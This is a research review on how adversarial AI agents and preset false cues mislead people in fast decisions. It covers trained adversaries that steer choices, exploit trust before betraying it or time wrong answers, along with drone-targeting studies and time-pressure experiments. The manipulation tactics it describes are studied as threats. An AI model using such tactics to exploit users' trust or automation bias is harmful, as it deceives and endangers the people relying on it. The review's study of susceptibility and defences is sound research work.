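# Human susceptibility to adversarial AI agents in fast decisions

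## What is an adversarial AI agent, and how is its influence on a fast decision measured?

An adversarial AI agent is an AI system whose designer or attacker chooses its outputs to make its user err or act against their own interest. The output can be a recommendation, a box drawn on a medical scan, an argument in a chat window, or just the order in which events appear on a screen. Researchers study human susceptibility to such agents mostly with methods from experimental psychology, where psychologists have timed simple choices since the nineteenth century, but their concerns come mostly from computer security.

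Quick decisions are hard to study because time pressure and misleading cues each lead people to make more mistakes, even without the other. An experimenter who combines a misleading cue with a deadline and only counts errors therefore learns little about the effect of either.

### Adversaries and aids that merely err

Every decision aid is sometimes wrong, but that does not make it an adversary. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes two alarm systems that helped people find faulty products. One gave a correct signal 90% of the time and the other 70%, and the designers made misses and false alarms equally common in both. Errors like these do not depend on what the user believes.

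In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had teams of three students play 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. Then an adversary took over and decided in each round whether the assistant would answer correctly. The adversary was a planning program built on reinforcement learning (a method for finding the actions that earn the most reward over time), and it was rewarded for lowering the team's score. It used a model of how the players' trust grew with each correct answer and shrank with each wrong one to weigh the harm of a wrong answer now against the influence it would lose later. When it chose to answer wrongly, it gave the same answer as the player who had been most accurate so far, provided that player was wrong in that round. When all three players were right, it agreed with them.

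The moderator's instructions in *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026), where a language model tries to spot a malicious AI teammate, describe the same pattern. They contrast it with that of an ordinary assistant, whose accuracy simply drops on hard questions. Nobody can tell from one wrong answer which kind of system they have, because the difference shows up only over many questions.

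An adversarial agent is therefore better defined by its goal than by its accuracy. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) distinguished its agents by goal. Its 233 participants discussed financial or emotional decisions with either an agent that aimed to benefit them or one of two agents with a hidden objective. The goal can also come from someone other than the builder, who can make an honest aid adversarial without changing its code. Lu and Li, writing on attacks against AI decision aids, cite a case in which a single piece of black tape on a speed-limit sign made a self-driving car's vision system misread the sign.

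An adversary does not have to present anything false. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained one that decided, before each choice between two squares on a screen, which of the squares would pay out. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it timed them so that people would come to prefer one square. Every reward a player saw was real. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, use the term malinformation for truthful information used to cause harm. They distinguish it from misinformation, which is false whatever the intent, and disinformation, which is deliberately false, and they note that researchers have studied malinformation much less.

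### Preset false cues as a stand-in

A false cue is a signal from an AI that points to the wrong answer on a trial, whether by mistake or on purpose. In many experiments, the experimenter decides beforehand, usually by a random draw, when a mock aid will be wrong, with no adversary and often no AI involved.

In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 participants sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, in a second session, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The probability that the advice was right was 90% in the opening blocks, then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% before returning to 90%. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained students to look for cancers in mammograms. Each condition had 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer on 60 of those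 100, marked the wrong place on 20, and was absent on the other 20.

In this method, the experimenter knows the truth on every trial and places the cues at random, so a difference in accuracy between true-cue and false-cue trials comes from the cue. The method cannot show how much harm an adversary would do by choosing when to mislead. Random false cues fall on easy trials as well as hard ones, and on the easy ones people see through them and may start to distrust the aid. The assistant in the trivia game avoided this problem. Preset cues therefore probably understate what a capable adversary gains from each wrong signal. In another respect they overstate that gain, because a real attacker does not always know the right answer and has to guess at the person's state of mind.

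Timing matters for the same reason. In *Position*, a paper on human factors in attacks on AI-assisted decisions, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) simulated a sequence of decisions in which a user's trust rose and fell with the AI's record. More frequent attacks were not always more effective, because users who had caught several errors stopped trusting the AI. This was a simulation, not an experiment on people, but it shows that a fixed schedule of false cues fails to adjust to changes in trust. Dezfouli and colleagues distinguish a closed-loop adversary, which responds to the choices of the individual it is playing against, from an open-loop adversary, which uses a model of people in general and never sees how that individual responds. A preset schedule is cruder than either because nobody has optimised it to do harm.

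### Fast decisions and speed pressure

A fast decision takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, usually with a deadline. By contrast, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a language model argued for assigned answers, many of them false, in chats of up to five minutes. The average chat in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes and had about six messages. In that time, a person can ask for reasons or notice a contradiction, and the model can persuade them. A fast decision leaves time only to glance at the cue and perhaps look at the evidence again.

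In a fast task, the adversary also has little time to act. Dezfouli and colleagues used a task in which people had to press a key when they saw common shapes and hold back when they saw rare ones. The gaps between trials were too short for data to travel to a server and back, so they ran the adversary in the participants' web browsers.

Speed pressure is a deadline, an instruction or a payment that makes people answer sooner than they otherwise would. Seeing an image only briefly does not by itself make a decision fast. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants each image of a simulated drone mission for 650 milliseconds but let them take as long as they liked to answer. The participants were uncertain but not under speed pressure.

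*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews three ways of applying time pressure: instructions, payments and deadlines. Instructions are easy to give, but people interpret "be quick" differently and drift back to their natural pace. Payments can be exact. In a scheme by the psychologist Paul Fitts, a correct answer within the time limit earned one point, and a wrong answer outside it lost one. When Fitts wanted speed, a correct but slow answer lost half a point and a wrong but fast one lost only a tenth. When he wanted accuracy, he swapped those two penalties. Deadlines are simpler, and one experiment that Heitz describes used a range from 200 to 700 milliseconds. If the deadline is too short, though, people just guess.

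All of these produce the speed-accuracy trade-off, in which people make more errors when they answer sooner, with or without outside influence. Researchers have known of it in choices since 1911, when an experimenter asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that accuracy varied with the time they took. The usual explanation is that the information reaching the eye is noisy and needs time to average out, so an early answer rests on less evidence. Evidence accumulation models describe this process mathematically. As *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains, neither speed nor accuracy alone therefore measures ability. A careful person and a hasty one with equally good eyesight will have different error rates, as will the same person on different days.

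### What the person knows

"Participants knew about the deception" can mean at least four things.

1. The person knows that the AI can err.
2. The person knows that the AI may deceive.
3. The person knows that this particular cue is false, because somebody has said so.
4. The person has detected the deception without help.

In much of the research, participants know only that the AI can make mistakes. Kunar told her participants that the box might miss a cancer or mark the wrong spot. Jones and colleagues' instructions included the line "The advisor may not always be correct." Peters and Scharlau told everyone that errors might occur, and gave half of them a stronger warning to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. Even that warning didn't say that the AI might mislead them on purpose.

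In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), 69 people saw part of an agent's path across a map and guessed where it was going. The experimenters told them that the agent might try to hide its destination. Such a warning about motives differs from a warning about mistakes. Someone who expects only mistakes can discount every cue a little, whereas someone who expects deceit has a reason to ask what the agent's behavior is designed to make them believe.

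A cue may still influence people who know it is false. Allred and colleagues review work on the continued influence effect, in which wrong information keeps affecting people's later judgements after a correction. Those studies concern beliefs held in memory, and whether a cue on a screen has the same effect is a separate empirical question.

Detection is the hardest of the four to establish, because people can detect half of it. After five chats, Jones and colleagues asked participants how far the advisor's wrong statements looked like mistakes and how far they looked like the result of an instruction to mislead. For the advisor that had been wrong in all four opening rounds, the average ratings in the first experiment were 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. People had noticed that something was off, and could not say whether it was ignorance or malice. (It was malice, by instruction. The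 consent form had also mentioned that the study involved some deception, which muddies the picture a little.)

### The false-cue cost

The simplest measure of influence is accuracy without an AI cue minus accuracy with a false one, in percentage points. Musaffar and colleagues used nearly the same measure as the reward for one version of their adversary: the team's expected score without the AI minus its expected score with it.

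A hypothetical experiment shows why the subtraction matters. People sort pictures into two categories, either alone or with a false cue, and either with or without a deadline.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with a false cue | False-cue cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Deadline | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

The deadline lowered accuracy by ten points both for people given a false cue, from 50% to 40%, and for people with no cue. The gap between the two conditions stayed at 30 points, so on this measure the AI's influence did not grow, even though errors rose. Without the "alone" column under both time conditions, an experiment cannot show whether haste makes people easier to mislead or only less accurate in general.

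The measure subtracts percentages, and dividing them can lead to a different conclusion when the baselines differ. If a person copies the cue on some share of trials and works alone on the rest, then to produce the figures in the table, that share must be 30/80, or 37.5%, without the deadline and 30/70, or about 43%, with it, even though accuracy drops by 30 points in both cases. Small changes in the drop should therefore be interpreted with caution.

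The baseline can also be biased. In Kunar's first experiment, people missed most cancers when no box appeared, more than when the box was in the wrong place. They had learnt to expect a box and seem to have taken its absence as an all-clear. Cues in a session can therefore influence even the trials without one. Peters and Scharlau avoided this by measuring unaided performance in a separate session, but everyone then had more practice by the time the advice arrived. Jones and colleagues counted how often people switched to the AI's answer, and had to allow for the fact that unsure people sometimes switch anyway. They assumed that a person with 20% confidence in an answer would switch 40% of the time by chance, and counted only switching above that rate as persuasion.

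### Sensitivity and criterion

Accuracy lumps together two ways of going wrong. A person looking for a target may be unable to tell targets from other things, or may be too ready to say "yes". Signal detection theory separates these with two proportions: hits (the share of targets to which the person says "yes") and false alarms (the share of non-targets to which the person says "yes"). *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives the standard formulas:

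d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is higher when the person is better at telling the two kinds of item apart. The criterion, c, is positive for someone who leans towards "no" and negative for someone who leans towards "yes".

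Suppose a person working alone has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16. Their sensitivity, d′, is 1 − (−1) = 2, and their criterion, c, is 0. An AI then starts marking harmless items as targets, and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.50 while the hit rate stays at 0.84. Sensitivity drops to 1 − 0 = 1, and the criterion moves to −½(1 + 0) = −0.5. If the AI's marks had only made the person more willing to say "yes", the hit rate would also have risen, to about 0.98, and d′ would still be 2.

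Computing d′ from false-cue trials alone can mislead. Suppose a person has an unaided d′ of 2, and a cue shifts their criterion by half a unit towards whatever it recommends without changing how well they see. On false-cue trials, every target comes with a "no" and every non-target with a "yes", so hits fall to 0.69, false alarms rise to 0.31, and d′ comes out at 1. On true-cue trials it comes out at 3. Peters and Scharlau found a similar spread, with an average d′ of 0.95 without advice, 2.46 with correct advice and 0.28 with incorrect advice. One participant scored −3.33 with incorrect advice, which requires consistently agreeing with wrong answers. They treat these numbers as a measure of reliance, which is the safe interpretation.

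Discussions of reliance also use the term automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. Musaffar and colleagues name it as a weakness that a compromised assistant could exploit, and Kunar explains the mammogram errors in a similar way, saying that people rely on the box and stop using their own judgement. But a drop in accuracy under false cues does not prove automation bias. In Peters and Scharlau's study, participants had a d′ of 0.95 without advice, which for an unbiased person means getting about 68% of two-way choices right. The advice was right on about 80% of trials. Participants accepted 45% of the wrong advice, so they were right on 55% of those trials, a drop of very roughly 13 points, yet their overall d′ nearly doubled, to 1.83. Some of that drop is to be expected when people use advice that is usually right. "Bias" is a fair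 word when people could have checked, the check would have caught the error, and they followed the cue anyway. It is not obvious that the word applies when the deadline is too short for any check.

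## How have AI agents misled people in tasks that take seconds?

Researchers have misled people in quick tasks in two ways. Some have trained an adversary against a model of human choices and then tested it on volunteers. Others have used mock aids with preset cues, which require far fewer resources and have produced more alarming results.

### Training an adversary on simulated people

Dezfouli and colleagues appear to have been the first to test trained adversaries on human decisions, in 2020. An adversary that learns by trial and error needs a huge amount of practice, which people are too slow to provide, so the team built theirs in two steps.

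Researchers first trained a recurrent neural network on records of people playing an ordinary version of a game, with no adversary, to predict each player's next choice. A recurrent network updates an internal state after every event, so its prediction can depend on the whole history of choices and rewards, not just the latest one. The researchers then froze the network and used it as a simulated player, which a second program, the adversary, played against thousands of times. The adversary decided what the simulated player would see or earn next, and received a reward whenever the simulated player made the choice the adversary was meant to produce.

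In the game with two squares, the network kept running when the adversary faced real people. It tracked each player's choices without making any of its own, and its internal state gave the adversary a running estimate of what the player would do next.

The method's weakness is that the network is trained only on records of people playing ordinary games. An adversary may push players into situations missing from those records, where the network's predictions could be badly wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks very small, with at most ten units, partly to limit this problem.

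In the task with two squares, the network was trained on data from 484 people and the adversary was tested on 157 others. Both squares carried the same number of rewards, but players chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time. The adversary did better against simulated players, who chose the target 76.4% of the time.

In simulated games, the adversary usually began by repeatedly rewarding the target square until the player settled there. It then had to use up the other square's 25 rewards, so it placed them when the player was almost certain to choose the target and would never see them. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target less often to save some rewards for later, and briefly rewarded it more often if the player strayed. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back to the target. With these players, the adversary put a reward on the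 other square just after each visit.

These tactics work best on the kind of player they were made for. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a textbook algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how well each option pays. This adversary led the algorithm to choose the target option about 73% of the time, but it led the network that imitated people to do so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human data got only 55.2% target choices from the algorithm. An attacker therefore needs a good model of its victims and the data to build one.

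A later competition used the same game, with far more people, to find the algorithm that could best bias players' choices. The organisers recruited 3,521 participants and paired each with one algorithm. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that the most successful approach was to design the reward schedule with a quantitative model of how people learn. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes an entry that instead exploited players' attraction to patterns. It paid out on the favoured side in a regular sequence with slowly growing gaps and suspended the sequence whenever the player chose the other side, so players who liked the pattern had to stay on the favoured side to see it continue.

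The 70% figure measures steering rather than error. Neither square was the right answer, so the game can't show how much a false cue reduces accuracy. Dezfouli and colleagues mention no deadline for this game or for their third, in which people invested money with the adversary over ten rounds. Every sum they invested tripled, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. The version trained to maximise its own earnings played 209 people. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people had come to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, trained to even out the two players' earnings, also succeeded, so the same method can serve hostile or benign goals.

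### Changing only the order of events

Of the paper's tasks, the one with common and rare shapes comes closest to a fast decision. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind, which made up nine in ten. After a long run of presses, it is hard to hold back when a rare shape appears.

The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes. It could not disguise a shape, add a hint or change the total number of each kind. It was open-loop, so it received no information about the participant's responses. Its only inputs for each trial were the trial number and how many shapes of each kind it had already used.

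Even so, the 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among people who saw the rare shapes at random points. That is 23% more errors, but a difference of only 0.6 percentage points over 350 trials. Even if every error had been a wrong press on one of the 35 rare shapes, the difference on those shapes would be only about six percentage points.

In the random-order data, people made mistakes on rare shapes more often as the session went on, so the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. It could not move all of them, because people who saw one rare shape after another would soon become more alert.

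Dezfouli and colleagues analyzed only people with fewer than 32 errors, a limit that three-quarters of the random-order group had met. This excluded people who were hardly trying, but also anyone whom the adversary pushed over the limit, so the true effect could be somewhat larger than 2.2 errors.

The result is small, but the attack was about as weak as possible. The adversary made no claims, so people had no false cue to notice or distrust.

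### Advice that comes after a first answer

An AI adviser with no strategy can do much more damage when people have little other information. In the simulated drone missions of Holbrook and colleagues, a robot gave its opinion at random, and people could take their time to answer.

On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, heard whether the robot agreed, answered again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot could not process the images, and it disagreed on half the trials regardless of the correct answer. It had introduced itself as fallible and had said that the decisions were up to the participant, so people knew only that the AI could err.

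In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. In the second, 423 adults did the task online and reversed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer. Decisions about whether to kill followed the same pattern, with reversals in 61.9% of disagreements in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

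The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people reversed their decisions. In the online experiment, they did so 65.1% of the time with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box and 67.9% of the time with the expressive humanoid. Whether the robot was physically present made no difference.

Before the robot spoke, people were right 72.1% of the time in the first experiment and 65.0% in the second. On trials where it disagreed with them, their final accuracy was 53.8% and 41.3%, drops of about 18 and 24 points. These drops combine the effects of bad and good advice. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was right whenever it disagreed with a wrong one, and more than a quarter of first answers in the first experiment were wrong. The harm from bad advice alone must therefore have been greater. Over a whole mission, accuracy fell less, by roughly 9 and 12 points,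 because the robot agreed on the other half of the trials and people then kept their answers.

The robot told participants that it was programmed to process images of this sort, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Deferring made sense if they believed the robot was better, but they were wrong to believe that without evidence. People who were unsure of their own answers also had little reason to find frequent disagreement suspicious. Confidence offered some protection. In the first experiment, people who stood by their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 beforehand, compared with 49 for those who gave in.

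The closest later military test, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found much less deference, though it did not replicate the drone missions. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also been to university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the published results for the easier trials, the public followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%.

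It is tempting to set 9% beside the 58% and 67% from the drone missions, but the percentages have different denominators. The 9.0% is a share of 1,592 trials. With 702 people, five easier trials each and AI advice in four conditions out of nine, one would expect about 1,560 trials with AI advice of any kind. So the total seems to include trials on which the AI was right, and trials on which it agreed with the person and there was nothing to follow. When Kahn and colleagues restricted their statistical model to trials with wrong advice, the estimates came out at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. Even these probably include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. (The same problem affects their finding that both groups rejected correct advice on about 45% of trials. Somebody who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing may well count as a rejecter.)

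Some real difference from the drone missions probably remains, most likely because participants could check the aircraft against a guide to the features on the easier trials. In the drone missions, people had only their memory of a symbol shown for two-thirds of a second. Participants in the aircraft task had also practised with feedback.

Training may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but this comparison cannot establish that, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were already far more accurate during practice (77% correct against 52%). The cadets still did better after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and experience with AI. They also paid more attention to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answer on 8.5% of trials when the experimenters described it as extensively tested and on 4.6% when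 they described it as still in testing. For the public, the two rates were almost identical.

### A false cue on the object itself

In both of these designs, people commit to an answer before they get the AI's. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) instead put the AI's verdict on the object itself, so people had no chance to judge the object on their own first.

Seventeen people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched the view from a drone flying over a landscape at a height of 25 metres. Objects came into view one at a time, each marked with a reticle (an aiming mark) that was red if the AI classed the object as a target and blue if it did not. The reticle stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and participants had to press a button for "target" or "non-target" in that time. It turned white for the last half-second as a warning, and late answers did not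 count. The experimenters told participants that the colour was there to help, that the AI was not perfect and that they should make the final judgement themselves.

Each person judged six blocks of 50 objects, alternating between midday light and a dim, night-like scene. The published results concern the dim scene, where people with a false cue were right only 43.5% of the time on average. If they had merely found the objects hard to see, they would have been guessing and right about 50% of the time, so they must have been following the colour at least some of the time.

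Baker and colleagues report no condition without the AI, so it is harder to work out how much the false cues lowered accuracy. With true cues, people were right about 92% of the time, a figure that comes from the simulated two-person teams. (When a pair disagrees, a coin decides, so the pair's average accuracy equals that of its members.) Accuracy was 48 points lower with false cues, but that gap includes both the benefit of true cues and the harm of false ones. If people without any cue would have been right 75% of the time in the dim scene, for example, false cues would have lowered their accuracy by about 31 points.

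About 15% of the AI's cues in the dim trials must have been false, since accuracy was 92% with correct cues, 43.5% with false ones, and 84.5% overall. Each person therefore saw roughly two dozen false cues, and the 43.5% depends on how hard the objects in those trials were.

Participants also differed greatly in how easily false cues misled them. When Baker and colleagues grouped them into imaginary teams of eight, the best member of each team averaged 82.6% with false cues. Picking the best member after the fact slightly overstates that person's ability, but the false cues clearly had almost no effect on some participants, and others must have followed the reticle nearly every time.

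### Why voting does not help

One remedy is to take a majority vote among several people, which reduces errors when they make their mistakes independently. If three operators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, because two of them rarely misjudge the same object. But if the same false cue misleads all three on the same 20% of objects, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single operator.

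Members of Baker and colleagues' simulated teams tended to make the same mistakes. Individuals were right 84.5% of the time, so if their mistakes had been independent, a majority of eight would have been right on about 98.6% of objects. The simulated teams of eight were right on 89.4% over all the dim trials. Nearly all their errors came from false cues, since the majority was right 99.0% of the time with true cues.

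With false cues, the majority vote of eight people was right 42.6% of the time, slightly less often than the average individual. Larger teams did worse than smaller ones, with pairs at 46.5%, because a vote amplifies whatever most people think, and most people were wrong. Eight fully independent people with an accuracy of 43.5% would do even worse, at about 36%. Shared mistakes weaken this amplification, which reduces both the benefit of voting when people are mostly right and the harm when they are mostly wrong.

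Weighting each vote by the person's confidence helped a little, raising the team's accuracy to 54.4%. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every answer, but under false cues these ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.16). Even at the highest level of confidence, people were right only about 58% of the time.

These teams were simulated. The participants worked alone, and a computer later combined their answers in every possible grouping, which produced 24,310 teams of eight. Real teammates might argue, or notice that one of them had seen something different, which could make their decisions better or worse. The number of combinations also makes the results look more precise than they are. Baker and colleagues cite more than 11.7 million simulated decisions in support of their conclusions, but all of them come from the same 17 people and, for false cues, the same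 couple of dozen objects.

### Votes from brain signals

Baker and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the brain registers the right answer while the hand gives the wrong one. Participants wore a cap with 32 electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers trained a classifier for each person on the signals around the moment the reticle appeared. They then let the classifiers vote in place of the people, weighting each vote by the classifier's certainty.

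With false cues, a vote of eight brain-signal classifiers was 68.3% accurate, nearly 26 percentage points better than a majority vote of people's button presses. Baker and colleagues had predicted that the classifiers' vote would also beat the best team member, but it did not. Over all the dim trials, it was 91.4% accurate, which was no real advantage over the 91.1% for human votes weighted by confidence. Combining brain signals with confidence-weighted human votes gave the highest overall accuracy, 93.3%, but with false cues this fell to 63.2% because the combination included the misled human votes. Whether to include people's own answers therefore depends on how often one expects the AI to deceive them.

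The recordings also suggest where the error arises. About 270 milliseconds after the reticle appeared, the signal over the back of the head differed between targets and non-targets, whether people resisted the false cue or followed it. Over the front of the head, the signal deflected sharply around the button press when people resisted the cue and was flatter when they followed it. Baker and colleagues conclude that the visual system had identified the object correctly, and that people followed the AI because they failed to notice or act on the conflict between the cue and what they saw.

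That result would be important if it holds, but colour could also explain it. On a false-cue trial, every target has a blue reticle and every non-target a red one, so the brain could be responding differently to blue and red rather than to targets and non-targets. A comparison with true-cue trials, where the colours are swapped, would help to separate the two explanations. The difference in response should reverse if it comes from the colour but not if it comes from the object.

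There are also two reasons to doubt the classifier's results. The paper gives different explanations for its success in the dim scene. One passage attributes it to signals of effort over the front of the head and the motor cortex, while another attributes it almost entirely to early visual signals at the back of the head. The paper's conclusion depends on the second explanation. The methods section also describes training each classifier on a balanced set of a person's trials and then applying it to all of that person's trials. If these included trials from the training set, the reported figure of 68.3% is too high.

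### Fast cues and slow cues

In the second drone study, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) examined the timing of the false cue. They kept the scene dim throughout and compared two versions of the AI. The fast version coloured the reticle immediately and was designed to be right 78% of the time. The slow version took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

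| Study and condition | True cue | False cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, dim scene | about 92% | 43.5% | about 48 points |
| Second study, fast cue | 87.1% | 50.2% | 36.9 points |
| Second study, slow cue | 90.3% | 61.1% | 29.2 points |

*Average accuracy of individual operators in the two drone studies by Baker and colleagues.*

False cues did more harm when they were fast. Baker and colleagues describe the response to the fast cue as blind compliance. They argue that with the slow cue, people had time to form their own view of the object, and the colour then conflicted with it.

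This is plausible, and it fits the idea that an early cue shapes a judgement while a late one has to overturn it. But the fast AI was also less accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that speed caused the difference. This confound may be less serious than it appears, because people usually rely more on a more accurate aid. That would have made the slow AI's false cues more harmful than the fast AI's, but they were less harmful.

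Some participants may also have pressed the button before the slow cue changed colour, since they had 2.5 seconds to respond and instructions to be as quick as they could. They had no false cue to resist on such trials, so the extra 11 points could come partly from these trials. That would still be a practical reason to delay an AI's advice, but it would not be evidence that people resist late advice better.

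Teams of eight were correct 74.1% of the time with fast false cues and, oddly, 100.0% of the time with slow ones, although individuals averaged only 61.1% with the slow cues. Simple voting is unlikely to explain this, since eight independent people at 61.1% would produce a correct majority about 73% of the time. But these teams gave more weight to faster answers, which would help a great deal if wrong answers tended to be slow. Missed responses may also have lowered the individual scores without counting as votes. The results rest on few false cues, since 150 objects at 90% cue accuracy include only about 15. The 74.1% also doesn't show that teams improved on the first study's 42.6%, because the two figures come from different voting rules.

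Brain signals again helped in the conditions where people did badly. Adding them to the human votes raised the eight-person team's score from 74.1% to 81.8% with fast false cues, and the four-person team's from 85.9% to 92.8% with slow false cues. The program that read the signals tried several cut-offs for response time and several phases of the session, and kept the combination that best separated targets from non-targets. Baker and colleagues used its predictions for trials it had not trained on, which is an improvement on the first study. But if the program also used those trials to choose the cut-off, the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

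It is also doubtful that the two papers describe different people. Both recruited 20 participants and excluded three, and both final samples had 10 women and a mean age of 24.2 years with a standard deviation of 5.04. Both papers give the same ethics application number. The second paper's account of the procedure mentions alternating blocks of low and high workload, which were part of the first study's design. This contradicts the second paper's statement that the scene was always dim. Perhaps the same 17 people did both experiments, or the second paper reused the first one's text. Until Baker and colleagues clarify this, the second study does not count as an independent replication of the first.

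## Does speed pressure make people more susceptible, or only less accurate?

Every participant in the drone studies by Baker and colleagues had the same 2.5 seconds to answer, so the results cannot show how a deadline changes the effect of a false cue. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the time allowed while keeping the advice the same.

One of two opposite predictions is that haste makes people rely more on the AI, because they have gathered less evidence of their own by the time they must answer. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, derive this from anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust away from it only with effort. People in a hurry stop adjusting sooner, so their final answer stays closer to the first one they saw. Fan and colleagues expect the same effect and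 think attackers could exploit it, since users who are short of time may skip their checks altogether. They infer this from earlier research and did not test it on people.

The other prediction is that haste protects people. Reading advice and weighing it against one's own view takes time, and people without that time may just stick with their first answer. Both predictions may also be wrong, and hurried people may simply make more mistakes, with or without an AI.

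These possibilities are hard to tell apart because hurried people can copy an AI more often without losing more accuracy to false cues, as in the earlier example with a deadline. If a person copies the AI on a share *s* of trials and otherwise works alone with accuracy *p*, the loss from false cues is *sp*. A deadline lowers *p*. If *p* falls from 80% to 65% and *s* stays at 30%, the loss shrinks from 24 points to 19.5, because the person would have gotten fewer of the copied trials right alone.

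### Puzzles against the clock

The clearest evidence that haste increases reliance on AI comes from Swaroop and colleagues, who had people play doctor to sick aliens. For each alien, participants read a list of symptoms and a set of rules, then chose one medicine. One medicine was best, a second-best one also worked, and the rest were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%.

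Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Participants under time pressure saw one clock counting down the session and another counting down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Those who saw the advice first followed 51% of the bad recommendations (second-best or wrong) without the clocks and 56% with them, not a significant difference. But people who had worked with the clocks kept up their pace after the clocks disappeared, so the untimed blocks were a poor comparison. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked for 20 minutes either with the clocks or without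 them.

| Condition | Score without clocks | Score with clocks | Bad advice followed without clocks | Bad advice followed with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

*Second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues. A second-best medicine counted as half a correct answer.*

Under time pressure, agreement with bad recommendations rose by 18 points among people who saw the advice first. Some of this rise may reflect coincidence rather than the AI's influence, because people who ignore the AI can still pick the same bad medicine, and unaided people made more mistakes when rushed. Coincidence could explain about 3 to 15 of the 18 points, depending on which mistakes the unaided people made.

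People who answered before seeing the advice had just as much opportunity to agree with it by coincidence, but their agreement with bad advice rose by only 8 points. Unless time pressure also made them less willing to listen to the AI, more than half of the 18-point rise must come from heavier reliance on it.

Relying on the AI made sense here. The clocks lowered scores by 15 points for unaided people and by only 3 for people with advice, presumably because most of the advice was good. An adversary would benefit from the same reliance. Even under time pressure, though, people with early advice took an average of 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 76 without the clocks, so these were not fast decisions.

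Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used shorter limits, giving participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice on assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that people caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds. But participants had to work out the right assignment themselves to catch an error, so an ordinary speed-accuracy trade-off would produce the same result. The finding therefore doesn't show whether false cues reduced accuracy more under time pressure.

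### Deadlines of a few seconds

The evidence for heavier reliance is weaker when deadlines are tighter. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 people search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Some had 5 seconds per image and others 10. They used a mouse to move a small window across a greyed-out image, which let the researchers see how much of the bag each person had checked. In half of the trials, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time first displayed its result as a red or green circle.

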